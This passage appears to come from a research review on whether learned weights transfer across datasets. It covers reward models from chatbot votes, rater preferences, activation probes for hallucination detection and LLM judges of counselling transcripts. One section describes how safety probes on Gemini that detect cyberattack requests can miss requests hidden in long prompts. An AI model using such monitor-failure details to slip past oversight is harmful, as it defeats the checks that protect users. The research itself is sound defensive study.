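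They then trained reward models on the LMArena votes, with and without a correction that swapped the winner and loser in up to 1,000 pairs with the largest values of the refusal feature. They tested the models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models on which guessing gets 25% of the safety questions right.

The model trained on the original votes scored 8.9%, so it had learned to rank many of the responses backwards. With 1,000 swaps, the score rose to 46.2%. Scores on other skills, including mathematics and following instructions, stayed within the original model's 95% interval.

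That result is impressive for so few changed labels, but the model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong, and the interval doesn't exclude a small loss of general performance. The swapped labels also no longer record what voters chose, so although they suit a developer who wants a safe chatbot, the original weight is better for forecasting LMArena votes. This choice also affects rankings, since the same swaps moved 16 of 30 chatbots by at least 50 points on LMArena's rating scale.

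### Raters, prompts and response pairs

The reversals needn't mean that the raters have different tastes. Movva and colleagues describe the making of a preference dataset as a product of three probabilities:

P(prompt) × P(two responses | prompt) × P(choice | prompt and responses)

Only the last factor describes the raters. But the features leave out the prompt, so the prompt can act as an unmeasured cause and change a weight even when the raters' tastes are identical.

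In Community Alignment, responses that emphasise environmental sustainability lose 34 points, although 75% of the raters call themselves centrist or left-leaning. In the examples, sustainability has little to do with the request. One user wanted stylish outfits for a formal event, and the rejected response recommended renting or buying second-hand.

Suppose that mentioning sustainability raises the win rate by 20 points on environmental prompts and lowers it by 40 on all others. If 10% of the prompts are environmental, the average effect is 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 40 = −34 points. If 70% are environmental, the average is +2 points. A reward model that learned only the −34 average would penalise the topic even in answers about recycling.

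Raters can only choose between the responses they are shown, so the response pairs limit which preferences a dataset can reveal. If both responses in every pair are secular, for example, adding more raters won't show whether people prefer secular or traditional values. PRISM and Community Alignment both told participants to start a conversation about values, but they generated responses differently. PRISM used 21 models, with settings that produce a lot of random variation, while Community Alignment asked one model for four responses with diverse values. As a result, PRISM's responses often differ in whether they engage with a topic such as abortion at all, while Community Alignment's differ more in content, such as how optimistic they are.

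*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced Community Alignment, argues that for this reason, some preferences cannot be learned with existing collection methods. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) tested the importance of coverage more directly. It trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and scored them on the same test set. How well a dataset's comparisons covered those in the test set helped explain accuracy beyond what the size of the reward differences explained, but good coverage alone wasn't enough.

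Differences between raters are the hardest to isolate. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) points out that in PRISM and Community Alignment, the person who provides the prompt also judges the responses. People who ask about religion therefore judge the answers about religion. LMArena voters also judge responses to their own requests, and those who ask for explicit stories presumably want them. To show that LMArena voters and HH-RLHF raters really disagree about refusals, researchers would need to have both groups judge the same pairs.

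The datasets also collect ratings differently. PRISM participants score each response from 1 to 100, while Community Alignment participants only pick the best of four. For PRISM, Movva and colleagues compared only the highest- and lowest-rated responses, which probably makes the effects look larger than they would between typical responses. The signs in the table are therefore easier to compare across datasets than the sizes.

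### Does the same label mean the same feature?

Features with similar plain-language labels aren't necessarily the same, even within one dataset. On Reddit, a feature described as giving a long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote has an effect of +29 points, while one described as giving detailed responses of several sentences with explanations has an effect of −10. PKU-SafeRLHF has two features for continuous prose instead of numbered lists, with effects of −12 and +1. Since similarly labeled features can differ this much among the same raters and prompts, a difference between datasets isn't by itself evidence that a feature's weight has changed.

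Labels fit their features only loosely. The correlation between a feature's values and the marks based on its description averages 0.33 across all 32 features and the seven datasets, which accounts for about 11% of the variance. The average includes features that Movva and colleagues later dropped, so the ones they kept must fit better, but a label can pass the test while leaving out much of what activates the feature.

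They also checked whether the features depend on the embedding model or the random starting point of training. On HH-RLHF, changing either one produced features with similar descriptions. But the researchers matched features by how similar their descriptions were, not by their values on the same pairs, and some matches are poor. One match links a feature for withholding instructions for harmful or rude acts to one for brief responses without concrete suggestions. In the main HH-RLHF results, avoiding harmful advice has an effect of +14 points, while giving no actionable advice has an effect of −2. More generally, according to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), autoencoders can perform as expected without learning reproducible features.

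It is safer to fix the features first and then measure them in every dataset, as Movva and colleagues did with their 12 descriptions. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) does the same with a list of personality traits, which a language model marks in LMArena, PRISM and MultiPref. But a fixed list can omit something important. When Movva and colleagues ran a method that has a language model propose general principles, none of its features for LMArena captured the preference for unsafe responses.

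### A weight for each rater

Within the Community Alignment dataset, Movva and colleagues could keep the features fixed and let only the weights vary. They gave each rater a separate weight for a feature and assumed these weights are normally distributed with mean β and standard deviation τ. A large τ means raters disagree about the feature.

| Feature | Average weight β | Spread τ |
|---|---|---|
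| Prose instead of a list | −0.37 | 0.42 |
| Concrete suggestions instead of ethical or philosophical critique | +0.39 | 0.22 |
| Emphasis on sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 |
| Emphasis on outdoor activities | −0.02 | 0.07 |

Raters disagree most about prose. If two responses differ only in prose, by one standard deviation, the average rater picks the one with more prose 41% of the time. A rater whose weight is one τ higher picks it 51% of the time, and a rater whose weight is one τ lower picks it 31% of the time. By the model's estimate, 18% of raters prefer prose to lists, so the average weight has the wrong sign for them. The τ for outdoor activities is small because that feature hardly matters to anyone.

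Movva and colleagues then tested whether personal weights improve predictions. They fitted one shared set of weights on raters with few annotations. For each more active rater, they adjusted only the weight on prose, using up to 16 of that rater's conversations, and predicted the rater's choices in the rest.

With so little data, the method pulls each personal estimate towards the shared weight. Suppose a rater's conversations give a weight of +0.50, with a standard error of 0.42. Since the error is as large as τ, the personal estimate falls about halfway between +0.50 and the shared weight of −0.37, at roughly +0.07.

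This raised AUC by up to 1.1%. The gain is small but statistically significant, and it comes from changing the weight on one feature that is active in only 16% of pairs. Selecting conversations in which the responses differed strongly in format also helped, especially when the researchers used only a few conversations.

Inconsistent ratings can look like personal taste. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that the median PRISM participant gave conflicting scores, at least 15 points apart, on more than half of the similar-prompt pairs they rated. However, *Diverging Preferences*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, attributes most disagreements between annotators to causes such as response style and vague tasks rather than simple noise.

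The estimates of τ on Community Alignment also seem fairly stable. When Movva and colleagues split the raters into two halves, the features' rankings by τ correlated at 0.77. The gain on unseen conversations is further evidence that some of the differences between raters are real. But a personal weight can still partly reflect the rater's prompts, since someone who mostly asks for itineraries may prefer lists for that reason.

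Some weights also vary by demographic group. The weight on sustainability differs by country and political views, and the weight on prose differs by age, gender and education. Movva and colleagues report only significance levels for these differences, not their size or whether any group's weight has the opposite sign.

### Stating and editing weights in words

People can correct a weight that describes them if it has a plain-language meaning. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, tried this with moral dilemmas and films. They had a language model write reasons for choosing each of two options and condense them into ten dimensions, such as emotional depth for films. They then located each dimension in the embeddings.

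About 900 participants made 20 choices each. After every choice, some of them saw what the model had inferred about three dimensions. One group could keep or remove each inference, and another could change its strength, for instance from "like" to "indifferent". The method then finds the weights θ that minimise

−log P(choices | θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²

where θ̄ summarises the participant's corrections. The first term favours weights that fit the choices, the second keeps them small, and the third pulls them towards what the participant said. A larger μ gives the corrections more influence.

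Using the ten named dimensions instead of ten random ones raised accuracy on unseen choices by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. The corrections had less consistent effects:

| Further change in accuracy | Dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove an inference | +4.5 | −0.7 (not significant) |
| Change its strength | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Corrections helped most when the model had seen few choices, and the advantage shrank as it saw more. Participants also preferred the corrected summaries of their tastes in every condition, including the film condition in which corrections didn't improve accuracy. People's agreement with a description of their weights is therefore poor evidence that the weights predict what they will choose.

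Wojtowicz and colleagues did not study whether the dimensions transfer between domains. The best values of λ and μ differed between dilemmas and films, so a new domain needs a small pilot study.

They also derived 15 dimensions for chatbot responses, such as conciseness and clarity, but didn't test them with participants. These dimensions captured 6% of the variation between responses, compared with 14% to 17% in the other domains. The dimensions also overlapped so much that, on average, the others accounted for nearly half of each one's variance. This overlap makes the standard error of a weight about 1.4 times what it would be if the dimensions were unrelated, so estimating a person's weights for chatbot responses would probably take more choices.

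## Error detectors: classifiers on a model's internal activations, moved to new data

Unlike the earlier features, such as skipped tests or a list format, features taken from a language model's internal computations usually have no names. As a model processes text, each of its layers (successive stages of computation, usually several dozen) produces thousands of numbers per token, called activations. Anyone who can record the activations can fit a probe, a small classifier that uses them to predict whether the model's answer is wrong. Running a probe takes little extra computation, because the model computes the activations anyway.

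### How a probe is trained and what its weights mean

To train a probe, researchers ask the model questions with known answers and label each response right or wrong. They record the activations at a fixed position, such as the last token, and fit a logistic regression with one weight for each activation and a constant b. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the score for "wrong" depends only on how far the response's activations lie along it.

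There are often more weights than labelled answers, so many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly. Researchers choose among them by adding a penalty for large weights. Suppose two activations are identical, so only the sum of their weights matters, and the best sum is 0.6. A penalty on squared weights is 0.18 for (0.3, 0.3) and 0.36 for (0.6, 0), so it favours splitting the weight evenly. A penalty on absolute weights, known as L1, is 0.6 for both. When two activations are nearly identical, L1 tends to keep whichever fits the sample slightly better and set the other's weight to zero. It therefore produces short lists of features, but the choice of features can be close to arbitrary.

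The mass-mean probe is a simpler method that uses no regression. It subtracts each feature's average activation on right answers from its average on wrong answers and uses the difference as that feature's weight. Like Δ, this difference doesn't control for the other features.

### Sparse detectors in six domains

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested whether a probe on a few neurons (individual units in a model's feed-forward layers) works outside the subject it was trained on. Earlier work had found that fewer than 0.1% of neurons were enough to predict hallucinations, which are fluent but false answers. They gave five open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. They multiplied each neuron's activation by the size of its outgoing connections, which gave hundreds of thousands of features. They then fitted a logistic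 regression with an L1 penalty on each dataset and applied it to all six.

The table shows AUCs averaged over the five models. Rows give the training data and columns the test data.

| | General | Legal | Financial | Science | Moral | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.861 | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
| Legal | 0.525 | 0.796 | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| Financial | 0.526 | 0.595 | 0.811 | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
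| Science | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | 0.802 | 0.572 | 0.523 |
| Moral | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | 0.846 | 0.530 |
| Code | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | 0.585 |

The average AUC is 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. Guessing scores 0.5, so the detectors lose 78% of their advantage over guessing. Vaddi and Vaddi describe the loss as about 28% of the detector's discriminative power, which measures it from an AUC of zero. The code dataset lowers both averages because the detectors hardly work on it. Without it, the averages are 0.82 and 0.59, so the drop is just as large.

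Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different kinds of knowledge involve different hallucination neurons, but their datasets also differ in answer format. The general questions have free-form answers, the legal and science questions are multiple choice, the financial task has three categories, and the moral and code tasks have two. The only strong transfer is between the legal and science questions. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that law and science share a style of reasoning, but these are also the only two multiple-choice datasets, so the probes may have learned to detect uncertainty when choosing between lettered options.

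Some detectors rank answers backwards. For the model Nemotron, the detector trained on code has an AUC of 0.210 on moral questions. That test has only 66 answers, but if about half are right, guessing would give an AUC of 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.07. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, even for the lowest of 150 transfer results. Vaddi and Vaddi propose that neurons which signal errors in one domain signal correct answers in the other.

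A simpler possible explanation is that the probe only detects whether the model answered "yes" or "no". If a model says "yes" too readily on code and "no" too readily on moral questions, most of its errors will be "yes" answers on code and "no" answers on moral questions. The probe would then need opposite weights on the two datasets to predict errors. Vaddi and Vaddi don't check for this, which they could do by comparing right and wrong answers among the "yes" answers alone.

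### Different neurons, yet positive transfer

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, used a similar method and found better transfer. Their three datasets all contain factual questions with free-form answers. TriviaQA covers general trivia, BioASQ covers biomedicine, and NQ-Open contains questions that people typed into a search engine. They sampled ten responses to each question from Gemma 3 4B and kept only the questions it got right every time or wrong every time. The L1 penalty left between 4 and 10 neurons out of 348,160.

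| Trained on | Tested on | Shared neurons | AUC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | BioASQ | 4 | 0.868 | 0.781 |
| BioASQ | TriviaQA | 4 | 0.626 | 0.502 |
| TriviaQA | NQ-Open | 1 | 0.721 | 0.653 |
| NQ-Open | TriviaQA | 1 | 0.684 | 0.622 |
| BioASQ | NQ-Open | 0 | 0.646 | 0.500 |
| NQ-Open | BioASQ | 0 | 0.809 | 0.540 |

The detectors for BioASQ and NQ-Open share no neurons, yet each ranks the other dataset's answers better than chance. Correlations between neurons can explain this. Of the 22 neurons that Cavus and colleagues examined, 19 have a correlation above 0.7 in absolute value with at least one neuron that the fit left out.

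Suppose neuron A separates right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.80, and neuron B carries information about errors only through its correlation with A, which is 0.7 among right answers and 0.7 among wrong ones. If both are normally distributed, B alone has an AUC of 0.72. A classifier fit on one dataset may use A and a classifier fit on another may use B, and each will work tolerably on both datasets, but only if A and B stay correlated in the new data. If the correlation vanished, B's AUC would drop to 0.50.

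The choice of neurons isn't stable within a dataset either. Cavus and colleagues refitted the detector on random resamples of the same questions. The average overlap between two lists of selected neurons, calculated as for the language features earlier, was 0.47 for TriviaQA, 0.69 for BioASQ and 0.45 for NQ-Open. The overlap of 0.29 between TriviaQA and BioASQ should therefore be compared with about 0.5 or 0.7, rather than with the 1.0 for identical lists.

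Vaddi and Vaddi found similar instability when they retrained a detector with different random seeds, with an average overlap of 0.47. Poor transfer is therefore weak evidence that the underlying neurons differ. The same neurons could be involved in both domains with different weights, and two fits could identify different neurons even if nothing had changed.

Balanced accuracy, unlike AUC, depends on the detector's threshold. It averages the share of correct verdicts on right answers and on wrong ones, so a detector that gives every answer the same verdict scores 0.5. The BioASQ detector scores 0.502 and 0.500 on the other two datasets, although its ranking is better than chance. Its weights carry over to some extent, but its constant b doesn't, so its verdicts are almost useless on new data until someone sets a new threshold.

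The transfer results also depend on how easy it is to detect errors in the target dataset. The NQ-Open detector scores 0.809 on BioASQ but 0.702 on unseen questions from its own dataset. Errors on BioASQ are easier to detect, as shown by the 0.969 that a detector trained on BioASQ reaches there. On NQ-Open, weights from TriviaQA do slightly better than weights refitted there (0.721 against 0.702), probably because NQ-Open has too few clear-cut examples to make a good training set.

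The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Cavus and colleagues moved detectors between similar tasks and left out questions that the model sometimes gets right. Vaddi and Vaddi changed the subject, the task and the answer format together. Neither study shows that the selected neurons cause wrong answers. Switching off the nine TriviaQA neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%. If those neurons mainly produced false answers, accuracy should have risen. Switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. In the other study, switching off the selected neurons had no detectable effect.

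### Freezing the weights and retraining the rest

A more direct test of whether weights transfer is to keep them and relearn everything else. Preiß (2025), in *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs*, did this with a two-part detector. An encoder, which is a small neural network shared by all layers, turns each layer's activations into a shorter list of features. A set of weights for each layer then combines all these features into one score. After training, the middle and later layers had the largest weights.

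The detector had to predict when Llama 3.1 8B would misjudge whether an answer was true. Preiß trained it on one of three benchmarks (TruthfulQA, HaluEval and ReFact), then on a second, and either froze the layer weights before the second round or let them change. He measured F1, which depends on the error rate and the threshold as well as on the ranking. These are the averages for the version that passes the encoder's features straight to the layer weights:

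| | F1 on the last training benchmark | F1 on the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on one benchmark | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Trained on two, weights free | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Trained on two, weights frozen | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Freezing the layer weights did not reduce performance, but the encoder could adapt to them. If a frozen weight is +2 and the new benchmark requires −2, the encoder can reverse the sign of the feature to produce the right score. Using one encoder for all layers limits such compensation but doesn't rule it out. The experiment therefore shows that the old weights can work with new features, but not that those weights are still right for the old features.

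The rise from 0.43 to 0.47 isn't clear evidence of better transfer either, because for a detector trained on two benchmarks, the "other two" include the one it was trained on first. With two rounds of training, a second version of the detector, which compares the layers' features with each other, fell from 0.72 to 0.64 on the last benchmark with frozen weights. Training was also unreliable. Preiß discarded runs that scored zero on validation data, including nine of the ten trained only on ReFact.

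The unmodified detectors are a plainer test because Preiß applied them to the other benchmarks without changing any weights. Their F1 fell from about 0.72 to 0.43. Using them to overturn the model's verdicts on those benchmarks would have made the verdicts less accurate.

### How much of the transfer was response length

A probe can also succeed by detecting response length instead of errors. Models that reason step by step before answering tend to write more when they get a question wrong. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) found that the median wrong response was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one, depending on the benchmark. A probe that has learned to recognise long responses will seem to transfer to any dataset where wrong responses are longer.

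The study compared five supervised detectors on three reasoning models and four benchmarks: one of trivia, one of mathematics and two of academic questions. Four of the detectors were a linear probe, a mass-mean probe and two small neural networks. The fifth, Feature-Gaps, processes each response once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest, and uses the difference in activations. Each detector had 256 labelled responses for fitting and another 256 for choosing its settings.

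To control for length, Braun and colleagues sorted responses into ten groups by token count, computed the AUC within each group and averaged the results. Each cell in the table shows the ordinary AUC followed by the length-matched AUC, both averaged over the benchmarks. "Moved" means the detector was tested on benchmarks other than its own.

| | Gemma 4 | Qwen3.5 | Magistral 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
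| Length alone | 0.701 / 0.521 | 0.677 / 0.527 | 0.678 / 0.523 |
| Linear probe, own benchmark | 0.810 / 0.771 | 0.792 / 0.756 | 0.754 / 0.720 |
| Linear probe, moved | 0.649 / 0.591 | 0.659 / 0.616 | 0.616 / 0.635 |
| Feature-Gaps, moved | 0.701 / 0.633 | 0.633 / 0.584 | 0.547 / 0.522 |
| Mass-mean probe, moved | 0.731 / 0.673 | 0.687 / 0.631 | 0.686 / 0.624 |

Length explains little of the linear probe's performance on its own benchmark, where matching for length removes only 12% to 13% of its margin over guessing. For detectors moved to new data, matching removes between 25% and 53% of that margin in eight of nine results. In the ninth, the linear probe on Magistral did slightly better after matching. Overall, about a third of the apparent transfer seems to be due to length.

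Counting tokens, and treating longer responses as more likely to be wrong, also ranked answers better than the moved linear probe on all three models. An evaluator with no labels from the new benchmark would have done better using response length instead of the probe.

Individual transfers vary much more than these averages. For Gemma 4, a linear probe fitted on TriviaQA has an AUC of 0.711 on the academic questions of MMLU-Pro but 0.461 among responses of similar length, so length explains all of the apparent transfer. A probe fitted on SuperGPQA, the other collection of academic questions, has an AUC of 0.836 on the mathematics benchmark and still has 0.750 among responses of similar length. Length can also hide transfer. For Magistral, the AUC on TriviaQA of a probe fitted on mathematics rises from 0.465 to 0.621 when only responses of similar length are compared.

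The matched figures for single transfers are rough because Gemma answers 89% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly, which leaves only about 11 wrong answers per group on average. Matching by length may also discard useful information, because a long response can be a sign of a hard question. If length is related to errors in the same way in real use, there is no reason to remove it from a forecast. But length is one of the features whose weight reversed between collections of agent runs, and a probe that relies on length without anyone knowing could reverse for the same reason.

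### Why a cruder probe can transfer better

The linear probe and the two neural networks scored between 0.754 and 0.818 on their own benchmarks, and lost between 0.098 and 0.221 when moved. The mass-mean probe lost only 0.014 to 0.041. With normally distributed activations that have the same correlations among right and wrong answers, the best linear weights are proportional to

Σ⁻¹(μ_wrong − μ_right)

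where the μs are average activations and Σ is the table of their variances and covariances. The mass-mean probe uses only the difference in brackets. The full formula also depends on how activations vary together, and that may change with the dataset.

Suppose two activations are higher on average for wrong answers, by 0.8 and 0.5 standard deviations, and have a correlation of 0.9. The best weights are about 1.84 and −1.16. The second weight is negative, even though the activation is higher for wrong answers, because subtracting it cancels noise that the two share. If the correlation falls to 0.2 in new data and the averages stay the same, the AUC of these weights drops from 0.75 to 0.63. With the mass-mean weights (0.8 and 0.5), the AUC rises from 0.69 to 0.73.

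Small training sets probably contribute too. Gemma answered 89% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly, so a probe trained on 256 responses has only about 28 wrong answers from which to learn thousands of weights. Braun and colleagues didn't test which explanation is right. More labels from the same benchmark would help with the shortage of wrong answers but not with the first problem.

They also built a detector that needs no labelled answers. For words that express doubt, such as "ambiguous" and "doubtful", they calculated the direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to produce each word. They did the same for words that express certainty, then took the difference between the two average directions. This gave four directions, for ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general doubt. To get the final score, they measured how the activations at the end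 of the reasoning align with these directions and multiplied the result by the average spread of the model's next-word probabilities.

Its length-matched AUCs are 0.684, 0.710 and 0.683 for the three models, higher than those of any moved probe. It did equally well on the 77% of Gemma's responses whose reasoning contained no words of doubt, so it doesn't merely count such words. No training set could tie this detector to one benchmark's correlations, but anchoring fixes only what the directions mean, not how strongly doubt predicts error. The detector would miss the errors of a model that is confidently wrong about a new subject. The comparison was also made by the detector's designers, and without length matching its score on Magistral was only 0.657, below that of the mass-mean probe.

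### Longer inputs in production

Benchmark responses are fairly uniform compared with what people send to a deployed model. Users may paste in a whole document or continue a conversation for many turns. Longer inputs are harder for a probe because it has to combine scores for thousands of tokens into one.

Braun and colleagues show how much an uncertainty score depends on the way it combines values across tokens. They took 24 simple questions and inserted counting sequences of up to 20,000 tokens into Gemma 4's reasoning while keeping its answers the same, so any change in a score came from the padding. Scores that add up uncertainty over all tokens kept rising, and scores that average it drifted towards the value of the filler. Braun and colleagues' anchored measure, which uses a single position after the reasoning, changed only modestly.

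*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) studies the same kind of shift in data for probes on Google's Gemini models. These probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks rather than wrong answers. Existing types of probe performed badly when moved from short inputs to long ones. The paper also tests conversations with many turns.

An invented example shows why averaging token scores can fail on long prompts. Suppose 50 tokens of a request each score 4, all other tokens score 0, and the probe raises an alarm when the average exceeds 0.5. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the average is 1, so the probe detects the request. In a prompt of 20,000 tokens, the average is 0.01, so the probe misses it, even though the same 50 tokens are present and the probe's weights still score them correctly.

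Kramár, Engels and colleagues designed new probes that handled the longer inputs, including one that takes the maximum score over the tokens instead of the average. In the example, the maximum is 4 in both prompts. However, taking the maximum makes false alarms more likely in longer texts, because more harmless tokens have a chance to score high. If one harmless token in 100,000 exceeds the threshold, a false alarm occurs in 0.2% of 200-token prompts but in 18% of 20,000-token prompts.

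The new design alone could not handle the other changes in the input, and broad generalisation also required more varied training data. Google has since used these findings in probes that run on Gemini for real users.

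## Counselling quality: judges whose ratings carried over

Hallmen and André (2026), in *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora*, used language models' scores of counselling transcripts to predict how highly experts would rate the conversations. Weights fitted to expert ratings from other training programmes ranked a programme's conversations about as well as weights fitted to its own ratings.

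### The conversations and the experts' scales

The data are 195 role-played conversations from one German university. In 57 of them, a medical student advises a patient worried about a tick bite. In 53, a medical student talks to a parent hesitant to have a baby vaccinated. In the other 85, a trainee teacher talks to a parent about a school matter. The outcome is one expert's overall impression of the student, on a scale from 1 to 5.

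Experts rated the medical students with the Berlin Global Rating, a short form with broad items on empathy, coherence, verbal expression and nonverbal expression. According to *Workplace-based assessment of communication skills*, students get the lowest empathy score if they ignore a patient's obvious cues and the highest if they consistently respond with understanding. *Smiling doctor, satisfied patient* reports that the form doesn't score specific nonverbal behaviours such as smiling. The medical course also has a checklist of empathic techniques, such as naming the patient's emotions. The experts on teaching used a questionnaire based on a different theory of counselling, but it covers many of the same techniques.

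### From 26 scores to one prediction

Each judge in this study is a language model paired with one list of questions. It reads the whole transcript and scores the student from 1 to 5 on each question, without access to any expert's rating. One list has five generic questions, on empathy, structure, clarity, responsiveness and engagement. The other has eight, mostly drawn from the Berlin Global Rating and the checklist. One of these is how well the student paraphrases what the other person says. This list also includes an overall grade but leaves out nonverbal expression, which a transcript doesn't show.

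Two models answered the generic list and two answered the experts' list, which gives 5 + 5 + 8 + 8 = 26 scores per conversation. Hallmen and André standardised the scores so that a judge's tendency to give higher marks in one training collection than in another wouldn't count. Without using the experts' ratings, they then condensed the scores into at most ten principal components, which are weighted sums that capture as much of the variation among the scores as possible. They predicted the ratings from these components using a linear regression with a penalty on large weights.

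They trained this predictor on two collections at a time and tested it on the third. They scored it by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the predictor ranks the conversations in the same order as the experts, 0 if the two orders are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

| Training data | Tick bite | Vaccination | Parent–teacher | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other two collections | 0.485 | 0.486 | 0.597 | 0.523 |
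| The other two, cut to the size used in the row below | 0.476 | 0.452 | 0.595 | 0.508 |
| The same collection | 0.415 | 0.423 | 0.559 | 0.466 |

For the bottom row, Hallmen and André split each collection into fifths, predicted each fifth from the other four, and averaged over 20 random splits.

When Hallmen and André compared predictors within each fifth, the one trained on other programmes' data outperformed the one trained on a programme's own data by only 0.006, and it was ahead in only 14 of the 20 splits. Without comparing within fifths, the advantage appeared to be 0.057 (95% interval 0.038 to 0.077).

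The likely reason is that the bottom row ranks all of a collection's conversations together, although five different predictors scored them. If one fifth contains unusually good conversations, the other four are below average, so a predictor trained on them gives lower scores. For example, if three conversations are rated 2, 3 and 4, and each prediction is the average of the other two ratings, the predictions are 3.5, 3 and 2.5, which reverses the order. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, show that this bias affects many kinds of predictor. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) describes a similar bias in AUC, which disappears when AUC is calculated separately for each fold. The weights from elsewhere were therefore about as good as local ones, but probably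 not better.

The study's main comparison, 0.533 against 0.420, is for a predictor that also uses 28 mostly nonverbal features. For that predictor, a gap of 0.065 remains within the fifths, so outside data may really have helped.

A correlation of 0.52 is moderate, but the experts didn't agree closely with each other either. When two of them rated the same vaccination or parent–teacher conversation, they gave the same grade only 42% to 47% of the time. The actors' ratings correlated with the expert's at 0.33 for the tick-bite conversations and 0.47 for vaccination, where the predictor did slightly better. The predictor ranks conversations better than it predicts their grades: with the nonverbal features included, its average prediction was 3.28 for conversations rated 2 and only 3.94 for those rated 5.

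### Asking for what the experts rate

With the same model, Gemma 3 12B, the experts' list of questions reached an average correlation of 0.418 on held-out collections, compared with 0.321 for the generic list alone. The experts' list is longer and includes an overall grade, so the gain may not come only from the experts' concepts.

The detailed descriptions of each score in the experts' forms hardly mattered. When Hallmen and André kept the eight questions but replaced these descriptions with one-line explanations, the correlation was still 0.414. The gain over the generic list was largest for the parent–teacher conversations (from 0.299 to 0.423), even though the questions came from the medical programme. The best single judge reached 0.448, and combining judges improved on that.

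### Other features

| Features | Trained on the other two collections | Trained on the same collection |
|---|---|---|
| Four judges | 0.523 | 0.466 |
| Voice, face and gaze | 0.161 | −0.066 |
| Turn-taking and other interaction measures | 0.004 | 0.022 |
| Simple transcript statistics, such as word length | 0.044 | −0.054 |
| Sentence embeddings | 0.052 | 0.141 |

The features outside the first row barely predicted ratings within their own collection, so their low figures don't show that weights changed. Adding the voice, face and gaze features to the judges raised the average correlation by 0.011, with an interval that includes zero.

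Nonverbal behaviour may matter more than the table suggests. In an earlier analysis of tick-bite consultations, *A novel multi-measure approach to study medical students’ communication performance*, Zerbini, Schneider and colleagues (2025) found that nonverbal measures explained 31% of the variance in the expert's ratings, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.56. They also measured skin conductance and counted listening signals such as "hmm", which Hallmen and André didn't have. But they fitted and evaluated their regression on the same 43 students, about half of whom were in their first semester.

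### Why the weights held

Training on one collection at a time gives a useful clue. These are the correlations for the four judges without nonverbal features:

| Trained on | Tested on tick bite | Tested on vaccination | Tested on parent–teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tick bite | – | 0.492 | 0.587 |
| Vaccination | 0.482 | – | 0.589 |
| Parent–teacher | 0.479 | 0.487 | – |

For any test collection, the choice of source collection changes the correlation by at most 0.005. Even with the nonverbal features added, the lowest correlation is 0.469, for the transfer from tick bites to vaccination.

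Hallmen and André conclude that the result doesn't depend on the two medical collections resembling each other, because transfers between teaching and medicine average 0.536, against 0.487 between the medical collections. That comparison is unfair, because the first average includes tests on the parent–teacher conversations, which are easier to predict from any source. But their conclusion still holds when only the medical tests are compared. Training on the other medical collection beats training on the parent–teacher conversations by only 0.003 on one and 0.005 on the other.

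The predictor may also have needed to learn very little from the experts' ratings. Its average correlation was the same whether Hallmen and André allowed one principal component or 50. With one component, the ratings affect the ranking only by setting the sign of a single weight. The predictor therefore seems to rank conversations by something close to the judges' general impression. This is an inference, because Hallmen and André don't report the fitted weights, but it would explain why the source hardly matters.

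Individual scores were less stable. Across the three collections, correlations with the expert's rating were 0.33, 0.35 and 0.38 for coherence, and −0.18, 0.27 and 0.15 for verbal expression. The change of sign for verbal expression may be noise, because the standard error of a correlation is about 0.14 with just over 50 conversations, and verbal expression is among the least stable of many scores.

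Averaging limits the damage even if the reversal is real. If each of the 26 scores correlates at 0.30 with the rating and at 0.30 with every other score, their average correlates at 0.52 with the rating. Changing one score's correlation with the rating to −0.18 lowers the average's correlation only to 0.49.

A shared definition of good counselling may also explain why the ratings carried over. One further judge, outside the main predictor, scored how completely a student went through the phases of a conversation, from opening to closing. *AI-Based Feedback in Counselling Competence Training of Prospective Teachers* (2025) describes how trainee teachers learn to apply the model these phases come from and to mark the phases in their own transcripts. Yet the score correlated with the expert's rating in all three collections, most strongly for vaccination (0.33, 0.44 and 0.40, in the same order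 as before).

Results from other fields fit this explanation. In *TherapyGym* (2026), a judge given an established scale for rating therapists correlated with human raters at 0.56 on average. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a judge's correlation with the human average was 0.575 for image generation but only 0.171 for outreach and 0.156 for inventing acronyms. The human raters in that study also agreed weakly with one another, at 0.298 on average, and a judge's scores have little to predict when people don't share a standard.

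The similar settings may also have helped, but the study can't test this because every conversation was a short role-play in German at the same university.

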